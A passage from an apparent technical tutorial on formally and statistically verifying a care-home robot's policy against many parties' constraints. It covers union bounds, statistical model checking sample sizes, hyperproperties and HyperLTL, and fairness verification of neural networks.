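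Treewidth makes this precise. We can arrange the variables in overlapping groups that form a tree, so that each clause fits inside some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. For treewidth w, counting takes time roughly proportional to 2^w times the number of groups. The chain has treewidth 2, however many parties join it. With real constraints, the groups must also reflect the world model. If wet weather makes the robot skip both the gardening and the outdoor walk, a clause about the gardening and a clause about the walk are linked even though they share no variables.

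## Probability limits: separate guarantees, joint guarantees and shared simulations

The insurer accepts a probability of failure within 1,000 steps of at most 1%. If twenty parties each set such a limit for their own constraint, the limits together allow something to go wrong for someone on as many as 20 runs out of 100. The care home's owner might wrongly take them to mean that this happens on at most 1 run out of 100.

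Let F_i be the event that party i's constraint fails on a run. In optimisation, an individual chance constraint limits the probability of each failure separately, P(F_i) ≤ ε_i, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one constraint fails, P(F_1 ∪ … ∪ F_k) ≤ ε. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) credits the joint form to Miller and Wagner (1965). A verifier can check the individual limits one party at a time, but not the joint limit.

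### Bounds from the separate probabilities

Adding up the twenty separate failure probabilities counts some runs more than once. A run on which one constraint fails adds its probability to the sum once, and a run on which three fail adds it three times. The joint failure probability counts each such run only once, so it can't exceed the sum. It also can't be smaller than any single party's failure probability, because whenever that party's constraint fails, something has failed. Together:

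max P(F_i) ≤ P(F_1 ∪ … ∪ F_k) ≤ P(F_1) + … + P(F_k)

The right-hand half is the union bound, also called Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality. For twenty constraints that each fail with probability 1%, the joint figure depends on how the failures overlap:

| How the failures overlap | Probability that any constraint fails |
|---|---|
| All twenty constraints fail on the same runs | 1% |
| The failures are independent | 1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2% |
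| No two constraints ever fail on the same run | 20% |

To guarantee a joint limit of 1% through the union bound, the owner can give each of the twenty parties an equal share, 0.05%. If the failures are independent, these limits are barely stricter than necessary, since the joint failure probability can still reach 0.995%. If a flat battery makes all twenty constraints fail on the same runs, the joint failure probability is at most 0.05%, so the limits are twenty times stricter than necessary.

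Equal shares are useful when the parties need to know their limits in advance. Once the policy is fixed, a verifier can instead add up the failure probabilities it has computed. If one constraint fails with probability 0.6% and the other nineteen with probability 0.02% each, the sum is 0.98%, so the policy meets a joint limit of 1% even though the first constraint is far above its equal share of 0.05%.

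For the clauses over random bits, the bound soon becomes useless as parties are added. Each clause fails with probability 1/8, so the bound for the three clauses worked out earlier is 37.5%, while the true figure is 34.4%. With eight parties the bound reaches 100% and gives no information. No formula that uses only the separate probabilities could do better, because eight clauses over the same three bits, one for each pattern of negations, can never all be true together, while eight copies of one clause fail with probability only 1/8.

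Knowing how often pairs of constraints fail together can tighten the bound. If we put the parties in order, each new party adds only the runs on which its constraint fails and no earlier one does. The probability of these runs is at most P(F_i) minus the overlap with the previous party, meaning the probability that both constraints fail. We can therefore subtract nineteen overlaps from the sum. If all twenty constraints fail on the same runs, the bound becomes 20% − 19% = 1%, which is exact. If the failures are independent, each overlap is only 0.01% and the bound falls only to 19.81%. Subtracting the overlaps of all 190 pairs gives a lower bound (18.1% for independent failures), because a run with m failures then counts m − m(m−1)/2 times, which is never more than once. With monitors of 7 states, each overlap requires a product of at most 490,000 states, so all 190 pairs need at most about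 93 million states in total, still far fewer than the full product may have.

### Exact computation of the joint figure

Some joint limits are as easy to compute as individual ones. If every constraint only forbids certain states, as the insurer's constraint forbids collisions, the verifier can merge all the forbidden states into one set. The computation then takes no longer than it would for the insurer's constraint alone, regardless of the number of parties.

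Constraints with memory need the product of the closed system and all the monitors. The computation can stop following a run at its first failure, which leaves 6 live states per monitor, but with twenty monitors the product can still have up to 6^20 × 10,000, or about 4 × 10^19, states. For run-by-run constraints, the violation automaton avoided the product by guessing at the start which constraint would fail. This does not work for probabilities, because a run on which three constraints fail has three correct guesses and would be counted three times, giving the union bound again. The twenty call-bell monitors have a much smaller product of 1.01 million states, so 1,000 rounds take about a billion updates, which a laptop can handle.

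When the policy has not yet been chosen, the number of objectives matters even in tiny models. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) compared exact tools with simulation for finding the best trade-offs between several objectives. An exact tool needed 0.1 seconds for a model with 77 states and two objectives, but had not finished after an hour on a related model with 317 states and six objectives. Simulation produced an approximation in 10 seconds to 8.4 minutes, depending on the settings.

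Joint limits arise in planning a power grid or a stock of goods under uncertainty, and optimisers often split the risk among the constraints to make the problem tractable. In the setting of *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), where the probabilities are uncertain, splitting turns each limit into a simple linear inequality. The resulting plan can be too cautious even if the planner divides the risk optimally, an approach that *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) reviews as risk allocation. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) finds equal shares overly conservative when only a few constraints are ever violated or when some are perfectly correlated. The bound is loose in the benchmarks of *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) because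 the same noise drives every constraint.

If h_i is the amount by which constraint i is exceeded, all the constraints hold exactly when the largest h_i is at most zero. The joint limit can therefore be replaced, without approximation, by a single limit on this maximum. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that the maximum causes problems for some methods but works well with most methods based on sampling. The same is true in verification, where sampling-based methods have become a field of their own.

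### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from simulated runs. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) contrasts this with the numerical approach, which computes the probabilities from the model itself.

1. The simulator starts the closed system in its initial state. At each step it draws the robot's action from the policy and the next state from the world model, until it has a run of 1,000 steps.
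2. All twenty monitors read the run as it unfolds. At the end, each reports 1 if its constraint failed and 0 if it held.
3. The simulator repeats this n times, with fresh random numbers for every run.
4. For each party, the fraction of runs with a 1 is the estimated failure probability, and a statistical formula puts an interval around it.

The simulator stores the current state, the twenty monitors' current states and twenty counters. It never builds the product, because a run is in only one combination of monitor states at a time. The monitors' sizes therefore add rather than multiply. D'Argenio and colleagues took 3 to 11 seconds to evaluate two objectives on a model with an estimated 2.7 billion states, while the exact tool timed out.

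The insurer's 1% describes the robot, while the 95% confidence of an interval describes the procedure used to calculate it. If many verifiers repeated the whole simulation, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true probability.

### How many runs

Let X_j be 1 if the constraint fails on run j and 0 otherwise, let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the average of the n outcomes. For any s > 0, the estimate is too high by ε or more exactly when e^(s·Σ(X_j − p)) is at least e^(snε). A positive random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the left-hand side is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for outcomes between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). The best choice, s = 4ε, turns this into e^(−2nε²). Underestimates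 obey the same bound, so

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep the right-hand side below an allowed error δ, the verifier needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs, regardless of the model's size.

If each of twenty parties' intervals has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The union bound solves it too, when applied to the chance that each party's interval is wrong instead of the chance that each party's constraint fails. If each interval is wrong with probability at most 5%/20 = 0.25%, the probability that all twenty are right is at least 95%.

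| Constraints estimated together | Error allowed per constraint | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18,445 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 33,424 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 52,984 |

The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of parties, so doubling the parties adds 3,466 runs. If the twenty parties simulated separately, each with its own 33,424 runs, they would need 668,480 in total. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, so greater precision adds far more runs than extra parties do.

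Sharing runs makes the twenty estimates dependent, since one unlucky batch can make several of them inaccurate at once. The union bound holds under any dependence, and D'Argenio and colleagues use it for objectives estimated from the same runs. They point out that Šidák's correction, which is slightly less strict, requires independence. For twenty parties, Šidák's correction would need 33,302 runs, only 122 fewer than the union bound.

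### One yes-or-no outcome for everyone

To estimate the joint failure probability, the simulator can also record whether any monitor reported a failure in each run. This is a single yes-or-no outcome, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the joint probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of parties. The verifier does not need to know how the failures overlap, because a run with several failures is counted only once.

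Calculating the joint figure from separate estimates takes far more runs. If twenty estimates each have an error of 0.01, their sum may be off by 0.20. To keep the sum within 0.01, each estimate needs an error of 0.0005, which takes about 13.4 million runs, and the sum is still only the union bound. To get both the twenty separate figures and the joint one, a verifier can treat them as 21 outcomes, which takes 33,668 runs.

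The same method estimates the joint probability of the clauses over random bits within one percentage point. Computing that probability exactly is #P-hard, but estimating it within a fixed error is easier. If the clauses are true for only one setting in 2^40, almost certainly no sample will satisfy them and the estimate will be zero, as it would be for clauses that can't be satisfied.

Parties often only need to know whether the failure probability is below their limit, and an estimate with an error of 0.01 is no use to an insurer whose limit is 0.01. If the true probability were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 299 runs would be less than 5%, so 299 runs without a failure are enough to accept the policy with 95% confidence. If no constraint fails in any of those runs, the verifier can conclude with the same confidence that the joint failure probability is at most 1%. Each party's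 own failure probability is no larger than the joint one, so all twenty individual limits are met without any correction.

A verdict that everyone's limit holds never needs Bonferroni's correction, even if the parties test separately. If the policy breaks a party's limit, that party's test wrongly passes it with probability at most 5%. The verdict "all pass" requires that test to pass, so the probability of wrongly reaching it is also at most 5%. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (2022), which formalises statistical reasoning as proof rules, has one rule for claims that at least one of several hypotheses is true, where it applies the correction, and another for claims that all of them are true. The correction is necessary when the parties want twenty separate results that they can all rely on.

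The drawback of the uncorrected verdict is false alarms. If each party's test passes a good policy with probability 95% and the tests are independent, the policy passes all twenty only 36% of the time. The 299-run test is even stricter, since a policy with a joint failure probability of 0.5%, half the limit, passes it only 22% of the time. Longer tests that tolerate some failures reject fewer good policies. With 10 failures in 2,000 runs, the upper end of a 95% interval can be as low as 0.92%, which is below the 1% limit. Some tests are sequential, meaning that the number of runs depends on the results so far. *BioMETA* (2020) compares simulated runs of one biochemical model with several specifications at once and keeps a separate likelihood ratio for each.

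### Tools that claim too much confidence

The value 0.92% comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures instead of the general bound in Hoeffding's formula. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend this interval because it is proven correct and needs fewer runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs 9,701 runs in the worst case, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's formula.

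They also surveyed the default methods of existing tools. A method is sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as claimed. Five of eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, but only two of ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a given precision did.

Many unsound methods assume that averages follow a bell curve, which works badly for the small failure probabilities that parties care about. The textbook confidence interval based on this assumption has a width proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, so the width is zero if no simulated run fails. If the true failure probability is 1%, a set of 50 runs has a 60.5% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tool reports a failure probability of exactly zero with "95% confidence". Budde and colleagues found a similar problem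 for average rewards. On a small model where a rare run earns a large reward, nominal 95% intervals from 500 runs contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

A subtler mistake is to compute an interval after every run and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Each interval may be sound for a sample size fixed in advance, but that guarantee doesn't cover a tool that uses the results to decide when to stop. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) find this error in most earlier work on models with unknown probabilities, where it invalidates the published proofs of correctness.

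The union bound can fix this too if the verifier divides the allowed error among its looks at the data, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth look, Hoeffding's formula requires 53,102 runs, about as many as for a thousand parties. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct at once, however long the series runs. Confidence sequences take advantage of successive estimates sharing most of their data. Together with other improvements, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best tool.

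### Rare failures, shared errors and unlimited time

Smaller probability limits take more runs to verify. For a limit of one in a million, the verifier needs about 3 million runs without a failure, or 3 billion steps of the care-home simulation. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (2025), which applies statistical model checking to communication networks on computer chips, notes that models with rare events may need hundreds of thousands of runs for accurate results.

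Two techniques make rare failures easier to study. Importance sampling simulates a distorted model in which failures are common, then weights each run to correct for the distortion. Importance splitting restarts many copies of a run whenever it gets close to a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) cites papers by Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards on both techniques for statistical model checking. With many parties, these techniques may undo the savings from sharing runs. A distortion that produces more collisions does not necessarily produce more late answers, and it can make the estimate for late answers worse. The insurer and the nurse might then each need their own simulation.

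The formulas also assume that the runs are independent. If the simulator's random numbers repeat so that every run occurs ten times, 18,445 runs contain only about 1,845 different ones, and the real error is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. More runs also do not correct a mistake that all of them share. If the world model underestimates how often residents step into the robot's path, the collision estimate settles on the wrong value, and the estimates for any other constraints that depend on people's movements may be wrong in the same way. The union bound does not account for this mistake because it combines only the errors that the intervals already cover.

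Whether a simulator can check a constraint also depends on the constraint's time limit. It can decide whether the robot collides within 1,000 steps because every run ends after 1,000 steps. "The robot eventually returns to its charger" has no time limit, so the simulator needs a rule for when to stop a run. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin that is tossed repeatedly. If the coin has any chance of landing heads, the probability that it eventually does is 1, and if it has none, the probability is 0. No finite series of tails can distinguish a coin that never lands heads from one that almost never does.

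Additional knowledge about the model can solve the problem. If the verifier knows that every possible transition has probability at least 1%, 299 tails in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that heads is impossible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes several methods that rely on such a minimum probability, and others that rely on knowing which transitions are possible. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that, without such knowledge, a policy can be learned with a guarantee from a reasonable number of samples only if the LTL formula can always be shown to hold or fail within some fixed number of steps.

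A probability limit may not make sense for a constraint that must hold forever. If the robot has at least a 0.1% chance of a late answer in every stretch of 1,000 steps, whatever happened before, it will eventually answer late with probability 1. A nurse who accepts occasional failures therefore needs a constraint that covers a fixed period, as the insurer's does.

### Constraints proposed after the simulation

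So far, the parties have stated their constraints before the simulation. Suppose instead that a party first studies the 18,445 recorded runs and then declares only those runs acceptable. The recorded failure rate is zero, but in a large model a new run will almost certainly fail. Honest parties can make a milder version of this mistake. A nurse who notices that late answers cluster around lunchtime may propose a lunchtime limit. The same runs then overstate the problem, because she chose the constraint to match a pattern in them.

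The simplest remedy is to run new simulations. D'Argenio and colleagues use one set of runs to select promising policies and a new set to evaluate them. A party that proposes a constraint late can also test it on new runs, but each round of proposals then requires another set.

The verifier can also prepare for every constraint that the parties could write within an agreed length. Suppose a language has 30 symbols, one of them a blank, and the parties agree to use at most 20 symbols per formula. There are at most 30^20 formulas, or about 3 × 10^29. Applying the union bound to all of them requires about 359,000 runs, about 19 times as many as a single constraint fixed in advance. The parties may then look at the data as often as they like and choose any of these formulas, including one like the nurse's, which has 17 symbols.

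For some families of constraints, a joint guarantee needs no extra runs. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error for all thresholds on one measured quantity at once. Suppose the quantity is the longest time a resident waits in a run. With 18,445 runs, the estimated probabilities of a wait of more than 3 steps, more than 4, more than 5 and so on are all within 0.01 of the true values, with 95% confidence in the whole set. The nurse can therefore choose her deadline after seeing the results. The same runs also give guarantees for quantiles and for the average over the worst cases, without dividing the allowed error among them.

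Deadlines need so few simulations because they can sort runs in only a few ways. If the longest waits on two runs are 3 and 6 steps, a deadline can accept both, neither, or only the first, but never only the second. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of runs that a family of constraints can sort into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" in every possible way. For deadlines it is 1. For a finite family of k constraints it is at most log2(k), as *Required sample size for learning sparse Bayesian networks with many variables* notes, so for twenty constraints it is at most 4.

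A finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough runs, all the estimates in a family are accurate together, even if the family is infinite. *VizRec* (2018) uses this to let analysts ask many questions of one data sample without being misled by chance patterns. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states a version of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem under which a family of dimension 10 would need about 12.4 million runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

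This number falls if we don't require an accurate estimate for every member of the family. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) fits a barrier function to sampled states and uses the VC dimension to bound how often it fails on new ones. A barrier function plays a role similar to that of an invariant. For a VC dimension of 10, a failure rate of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 43,700 samples.

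No fixed number of runs is enough for every LTL formula if the formulas may have any length, because a long enough formula can list any set of recorded runs. Estimating the transition probabilities first doesn't help, since a tiny error in one of them can cause a large error in the probability of a long formula. Suppose the verifier estimates a coin's probability of heads at 50% and the true value is 50.1%. The formula "at least 5,005,000 of the first 10 million tosses are heads" is true with probability below 0.1% under the estimate and above 99.9% under the true value. Parties who want to add constraints after the simulation therefore have to agree beforehand on a limited language for them, or simulate new runs.

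## Fairness between parties: constraints that compare two runs

Suppose a resident rings and the robot arrives at step 4. The nurse can tell from this run that the robot met her deadline. To judge whether the robot was fair, the regulator also needs to know when it would have come if the same resident had been unable to pay.

No list of acceptable runs can express the regulator's constraint. A robot that answers everyone at step 2 is fair, so the list would have to include a run where a paying resident waits 2 steps and one where a non-paying resident does. A robot that answers everyone at step 4 is also fair, which adds two runs with a wait of 4 steps. But then an unfair robot that answers paying residents at step 2 and the others at step 4 would also pass, since each of its runs is on the list.

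*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore defines constraints on the whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a closed system satisfies it if the system's set of runs, R, is one of the members. A run-by-run constraint is the special case whose members are all the subsets of some set A, which gives the condition R ⊆ A. The definition is broad enough to cover a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is one of the paper's examples, and the insurer's limit on collisions.

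The regulator's constraint is a k-safety hyperproperty, which belongs to a narrower class that is easier to check. Every violation of such a constraint shows up in at most k finite pieces of runs, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Ordinary safety constraints, like the resident's, have k = 1. The regulator's has k = 2, because showing a violation takes two runs with the same events, where the robot has answered the paying resident but not the other. The confidentiality theorem for the operating-system kernel seL4 also compares runs, with secrets in place of ability to pay.

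### Two copies of the care home

Self-composition turns the comparison into an ordinary search:

1. The checker makes two copies of the closed system. A state of the combined system is a pair (s, t), with s from the first copy and t from the second.
2. It starts the copies in every pair of initial states that differ only in the resident's ability to pay.
3. At each step, it gives both copies the same outside events, such as calls and people walking past, and the same results for any random draws.
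4. It compares the robot's responses. If they differ, the pair counts as "failed".
5. If the search reaches no failed pair, the policy satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the path to the failed pair splits into two runs that the regulator can inspect.

Without shared random draws, two runs could differ through luck alone. But sharing them can also make the check too strict. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and goes at once on heads for paying residents but on tails for the others. Both groups have the same chances, but the check fails because the same toss gives them different results.

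Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version of this method and credit earlier forms to Barthe and colleagues and to Terauchi and Aiken. They show that every k-safety hyperproperty has a corresponding ordinary safety constraint, which k copies of the system together satisfy exactly when the single system satisfies the hyperproperty. The usual tools, including invariants, then apply to the copies.

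The 100 million possible pairs take up 12.5 megabytes at one bit each, so a laptop can still run the check. If the regulator tolerates a difference of one step, the checker also needs a monitor that reads both runs and tracks which copy, if either, is ahead. The monitor needs only four states ("level", "first ahead", "second ahead" and "failed"), which raises the maximum number of combinations to 400 million. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* shows that a finite automaton of this kind exists for every constraint in a widely used class.

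### More runs or more groups

Some constraints need more than two runs. Suppose the robot chooses which of two callers to help first, and the regulator wants a robot that prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Cem to also prefer Ann to Cem. Showing a violation takes three runs, one for each choice, so the checker may have to examine up to 10,000³, or a trillion, combinations. In general, k runs give up to 10,000^k. A limit on how many different treatments the same situation may produce can require even more runs, because showing that there are more than n treatments takes n + 1 runs. For such counting constraints, *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) gives an algorithm that avoids making a copy of the system for each run and whose complexity does not depend on n.

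Adding groups increases the number of comparisons, but each comparison still involves only two runs. If the care home has twenty payment bands instead of two, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of bands to compare. "All bands receive the same treatment" is then a conjunction of 190 two-run constraints, which a checker can verify one at a time.

| Method for twenty payment bands | Combinations of states, at most |
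|---|---|
| Every pair of bands, two copies each | 190 × 10^8 = 1.9 × 10^10 |
| One reference band against the other nineteen | 19 × 10^8 = 1.9 × 10^9 |
| Twenty copies side by side | 10,000^20 = 10^80 |

The second row works because equality is transitive. If bands 2 and 3 are both treated the same as band 1, they are treated the same as each other. This holds only if every situation is possible for band 1. If nobody in band 1 ever lives on the top floor, the nineteen comparisons miss any difference between bands 2 and 3 there.

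Symmetry can eliminate even more comparisons. If swapping the names of any two bands leaves the closed system unchanged, checking one pair is enough for all 190. However, someone has to prove the symmetry first, and a single policy rule that mentions a specific band, such as band 7, breaks it.

Transitivity fails when "the same" means "nearly the same". If the regulator allows waits to differ by one step, and bands 1, 2 and 3 wait 2, 3 and 4 steps, then neighbouring bands pass but bands 1 and 3 differ by two steps. Comparing every band with a reference band only guarantees that any two are within two steps of each other. For a single number like a wait, the checker can still avoid the 190 comparisons if it can compute each band's wait in a given situation separately. It computes the twenty waits and checks that the longest exceeds the shortest by at most one step.

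### HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃) to linear temporal logic. Each fact carries the name of the run it belongs to. Let *event* stand for everything that happens outside the robot's control, apart from ability to pay. The regulator's constraint is then

∀r. ∀r′. (answer_r ↔ answer_r′) W ¬(event_r ↔ event_r′)

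The operator W, "weak until", works like U except that its second part never has to come true. The formula requires the answers in any two runs to match for as long as the events match. It does not mention ability to pay, so ability to pay can differ between the two runs.

A regulator might find this too strict for a robot whose behaviour legitimately varies. A weaker constraint would require that for every run there is some run with the same events and the same answers in which the resident cannot pay:

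∀r. ∃r′. G(¬pays_r′ ∧ (event_r ↔ event_r′) ∧ (answer_r ↔ answer_r′))

This constraint has the same form as noninference, a security requirement in Finkbeiner's survey. It is a poor guarantee of fairness because it concerns only which runs are possible. If paying residents get a quick answer 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time, every quick run still has a matching run, so the constraint is met.

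It is also harder to check. No finite set of runs can prove a violation, since the missing partner might be among the runs nobody has examined. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) makes this point about a related security requirement, which is not k-safety for any k. Removing runs from a system can also make it violate the weaker constraint, because a removed run may be the partner that another run needs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this cannot happen with a k-safety constraint.

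To search for a violation, the checker has to follow the first run and keep track of every state that a matching second run could be in. With 10,000 states, there are 2^10,000 possible sets. The checker can record each set in 10,000 bits, so the search needs little memory but may take a great deal of time, as is typical of PSPACE.

How the difficulty grows depends mainly on how often a formula alternates between "for all" and "there is". *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL* is Even Harder* (2023) cites Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2015) and Rabe (2016) for this. Finkbeiner's survey gives the complexity for a fixed formula as the system grows:

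| Formula | General systems | Systems without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Only "for all", or only "there is" | NL, the class that includes searching a graph for a path | NL |
| One alternation | PSPACE | NP or coNP |
| Each further alternation | One more exponential | One level higher in a hierarchy inside PSPACE |

The last column applies to constraints with a time limit. If the regulator cares only about the first 1,000 steps, the checker can add a step counter to the state. This gives about 10 million states and no cycles, because the counter only increases. The "for all, there is" constraint is then in coNP, so a violation is quick to confirm. Given a run without a partner, an ordinary search shows that it has none.

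Tests suggest that alternation slows verification less in practice than in theory. *AutoHyper* (2023) measured running times for random formulas with one to four alternations and found that the times rose far less than in the worst case. Formulas that regulators write may be harder to check, though.

### Avoiding most of the pairs

The 100 million pairs are a worst case, and a fair policy may reach very few of them. Suppose ability to pay is a yes/no fact that never affects anything else. Each state then has one twin that differs only in that fact. If the policy ignores ability to pay, two copies that start as twins remain twins, so the search reaches at most 10,000 pairs.

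A verifier can use this without searching. "The two states are twins" is a relational invariant, an invariant about a pair of states. The verifier checks that the robot responds identically in twin states and that every step leads from twins to twins. This takes one pass over 10,000 pairs. *Relational Symbolic Execution* (2017) applies the same idea to programs with loops and arrays, where assumptions about pairs of runs reduce the search for both proofs and counterexamples.

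Relational invariants work best when the two copies stay aligned. Suppose the robot takes one extra step after helping a paying resident, to record a fee. If both copies always advance together, they are out of step from then on. The checker can instead let the paying resident's copy take the extra step while the other waits. *Constraint-based Relational Verification* (2021) presents a method that searches for such a schedule and the invariant at the same time, and the schedule can depend on the copies' current states. Pausing a copy also hides a difference in timing. If the extra step delays the next answer, the regulator has to decide whether that delay counts as different treatment before the verifier may ignore it.

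### Fairness proofs for neural networks

The care-home checker needs only a table of what the policy does in 10,000 states. A network that reads ages, incomes and other numbers may have too many possible inputs for a table, so a verifier has to analyse the network itself. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that self-composition here means duplicating the network. This doubles the number of neurons but can square the number of cases to check. For example, many networks use ReLU neurons, which are off when they replace a negative value with zero and on when they pass a positive value through. A network with 100 of them has up to 2^100 combinations of on and off, and two copies have up to 2^200.

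Verifiers therefore calculate bounds instead of trying every combination. Bounding each copy separately ignores how close the two inputs are. Suppose a neuron doubles an input between 0 and 5, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Each copy's value lies between 0 and 10, so separate bounds allow a difference of 10, although the real difference is at most 0.2. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) confirms this loss of precision in experiments and reduces it by refining the bounds of several executions together.

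Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, bound the difference between the two copies of each neuron directly. If the bounds are too loose, their tool SABRE splits the problem into a case where one of these differences is positive and a case where it is negative. They tested whether similar inputs always give similar outputs, on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. An earlier tool that does not split solved 115 problems, SABRE solved another 204, and 498 (61%) remained unsolved. On one of the five benchmarks, splitting on individual neurons worked better than splitting on differences, solving 31 additional problems to SABRE's 23.

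Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) used *FairQuant* to test whether 32 networks always give the same yes/no decision to two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or gender. FairQuant takes a region of the other attributes and bounds the network's output for each group. If the bounds guarantee that both groups get the same answer, the whole region is fair, and if they guarantee opposite answers, it is unfair. Otherwise the tool splits the region and tries again. With more than two groups, it computes one bound per group and compares the resulting decisions, so twenty groups would need twenty bounds per region instead of 190 pairwise comparisons.

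| Decision and protected attribute | Neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, race | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% | 101 seconds |
| Credit risk, age | 124 | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% | 1.2 seconds |
| Bank marketing, age | 300 | 87.03% | 0% | 12.96% | 71 seconds |
| Income, gender | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% | 4 minutes |

The number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. An earlier tool, Fairify, uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and similar data can be satisfied. After about half an hour, Fairify had reached no result for the income network in the table, and it ran out of memory on the largest network.

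Despite the high percentages in the table, FairQuant found at least one unfair pair in each of the 32 networks, so a regulator who demands equal treatment without exception would have to reject them all. The percentages also weight all possible inputs equally, but real applicants may be concentrated in the unfair part of the input space.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report a newer test on census data with networks of 24 and 50 neurons. When only the sensitive attribute could change, they proved 89% and 87% of the samples fair, in under a second per sample. When the other attributes could also vary, by up to 0.10, the figures fell to 22% and 27%, and the larger network took 99 seconds per sample. They do not report how many of the remaining samples were unfair and how many were undecided.

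Some of this fall is unavoidable. Athavale and colleagues point out that some inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary are always very close together. If all similar people had to get the same decision, a chain of small steps would connect an accepted applicant to a rejected one, and by transitivity the network would have to treat both alike. They therefore require equal decisions only when the network is sufficiently confident about at least one of the two inputs.

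*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) tries to avoid having to prove fairness after training. It starts from networks that Fairify has already proved fair and trains them in a way meant to keep them fair.

### Individual and group fairness

So far, the regulator has asked for individual fairness, which compares two people who are alike in every relevant way. Group fairness compares rates between groups. For example, the regulator might require that the probability of a late answer within 1,000 steps differ by at most one percentage point between residents who can pay and those who cannot.

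A policy can satisfy either constraint without the other. If residents who cannot pay mostly live in the far wing, the robot may treat identical calls identically and still reach that group late more often. If it favours paying residents in the morning and the others in the afternoon, the two groups may have equal rates of late arrival, but almost every comparison of two individuals fails.

Group fairness is not k-safety, because no small set of runs can show that a rate is too high. But with a fixed policy it can take less computation to check, because the verifier doesn't have to consider pairs of states. The verifier uses the nurse's monitor to compute each group's probability of a late answer, on at most 70,000 states per group, and then takes the difference between the probabilities. For twenty payment bands, it computes twenty probabilities, and the regulator only has to compare the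 highest with the lowest. If the model is too large for an exact calculation, the verifier can estimate the probabilities from simulated runs.

The individual check requires only a world model that covers which situations are possible. For the group check, the model must also include how often each group encounters them. If it underestimates how many non-paying residents live in the far wing, the check may show equal rates for a robot that regularly reaches them late.

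## How detailed the world model must be to serve every party

The world model must distinguish any two states that the terms of any party's constraint describe differently. The resident's constraint concerns the bedroom, the camera and consent, so a model built only for the resident can merge two states that agree on these facts, even if a call has been open for 4 steps in one and nobody is calling in the other. The nurse's constraint depends on that difference, so a model that also serves her must keep the two states separate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract world model can make verification more tractable but may make predictions less accurate.

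An abstraction is a smaller model that merges states of the concrete system, here the closed system with its 10,000 states. It preserves a constraint if a proof in the smaller model also holds for the concrete system. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (2002) calls this weak preservation. Under strong preservation, a constraint that fails in the smaller model also fails in the concrete system. Weak preservation allows larger reductions, but a failed check then doesn't show whether the concrete system violates the constraint.

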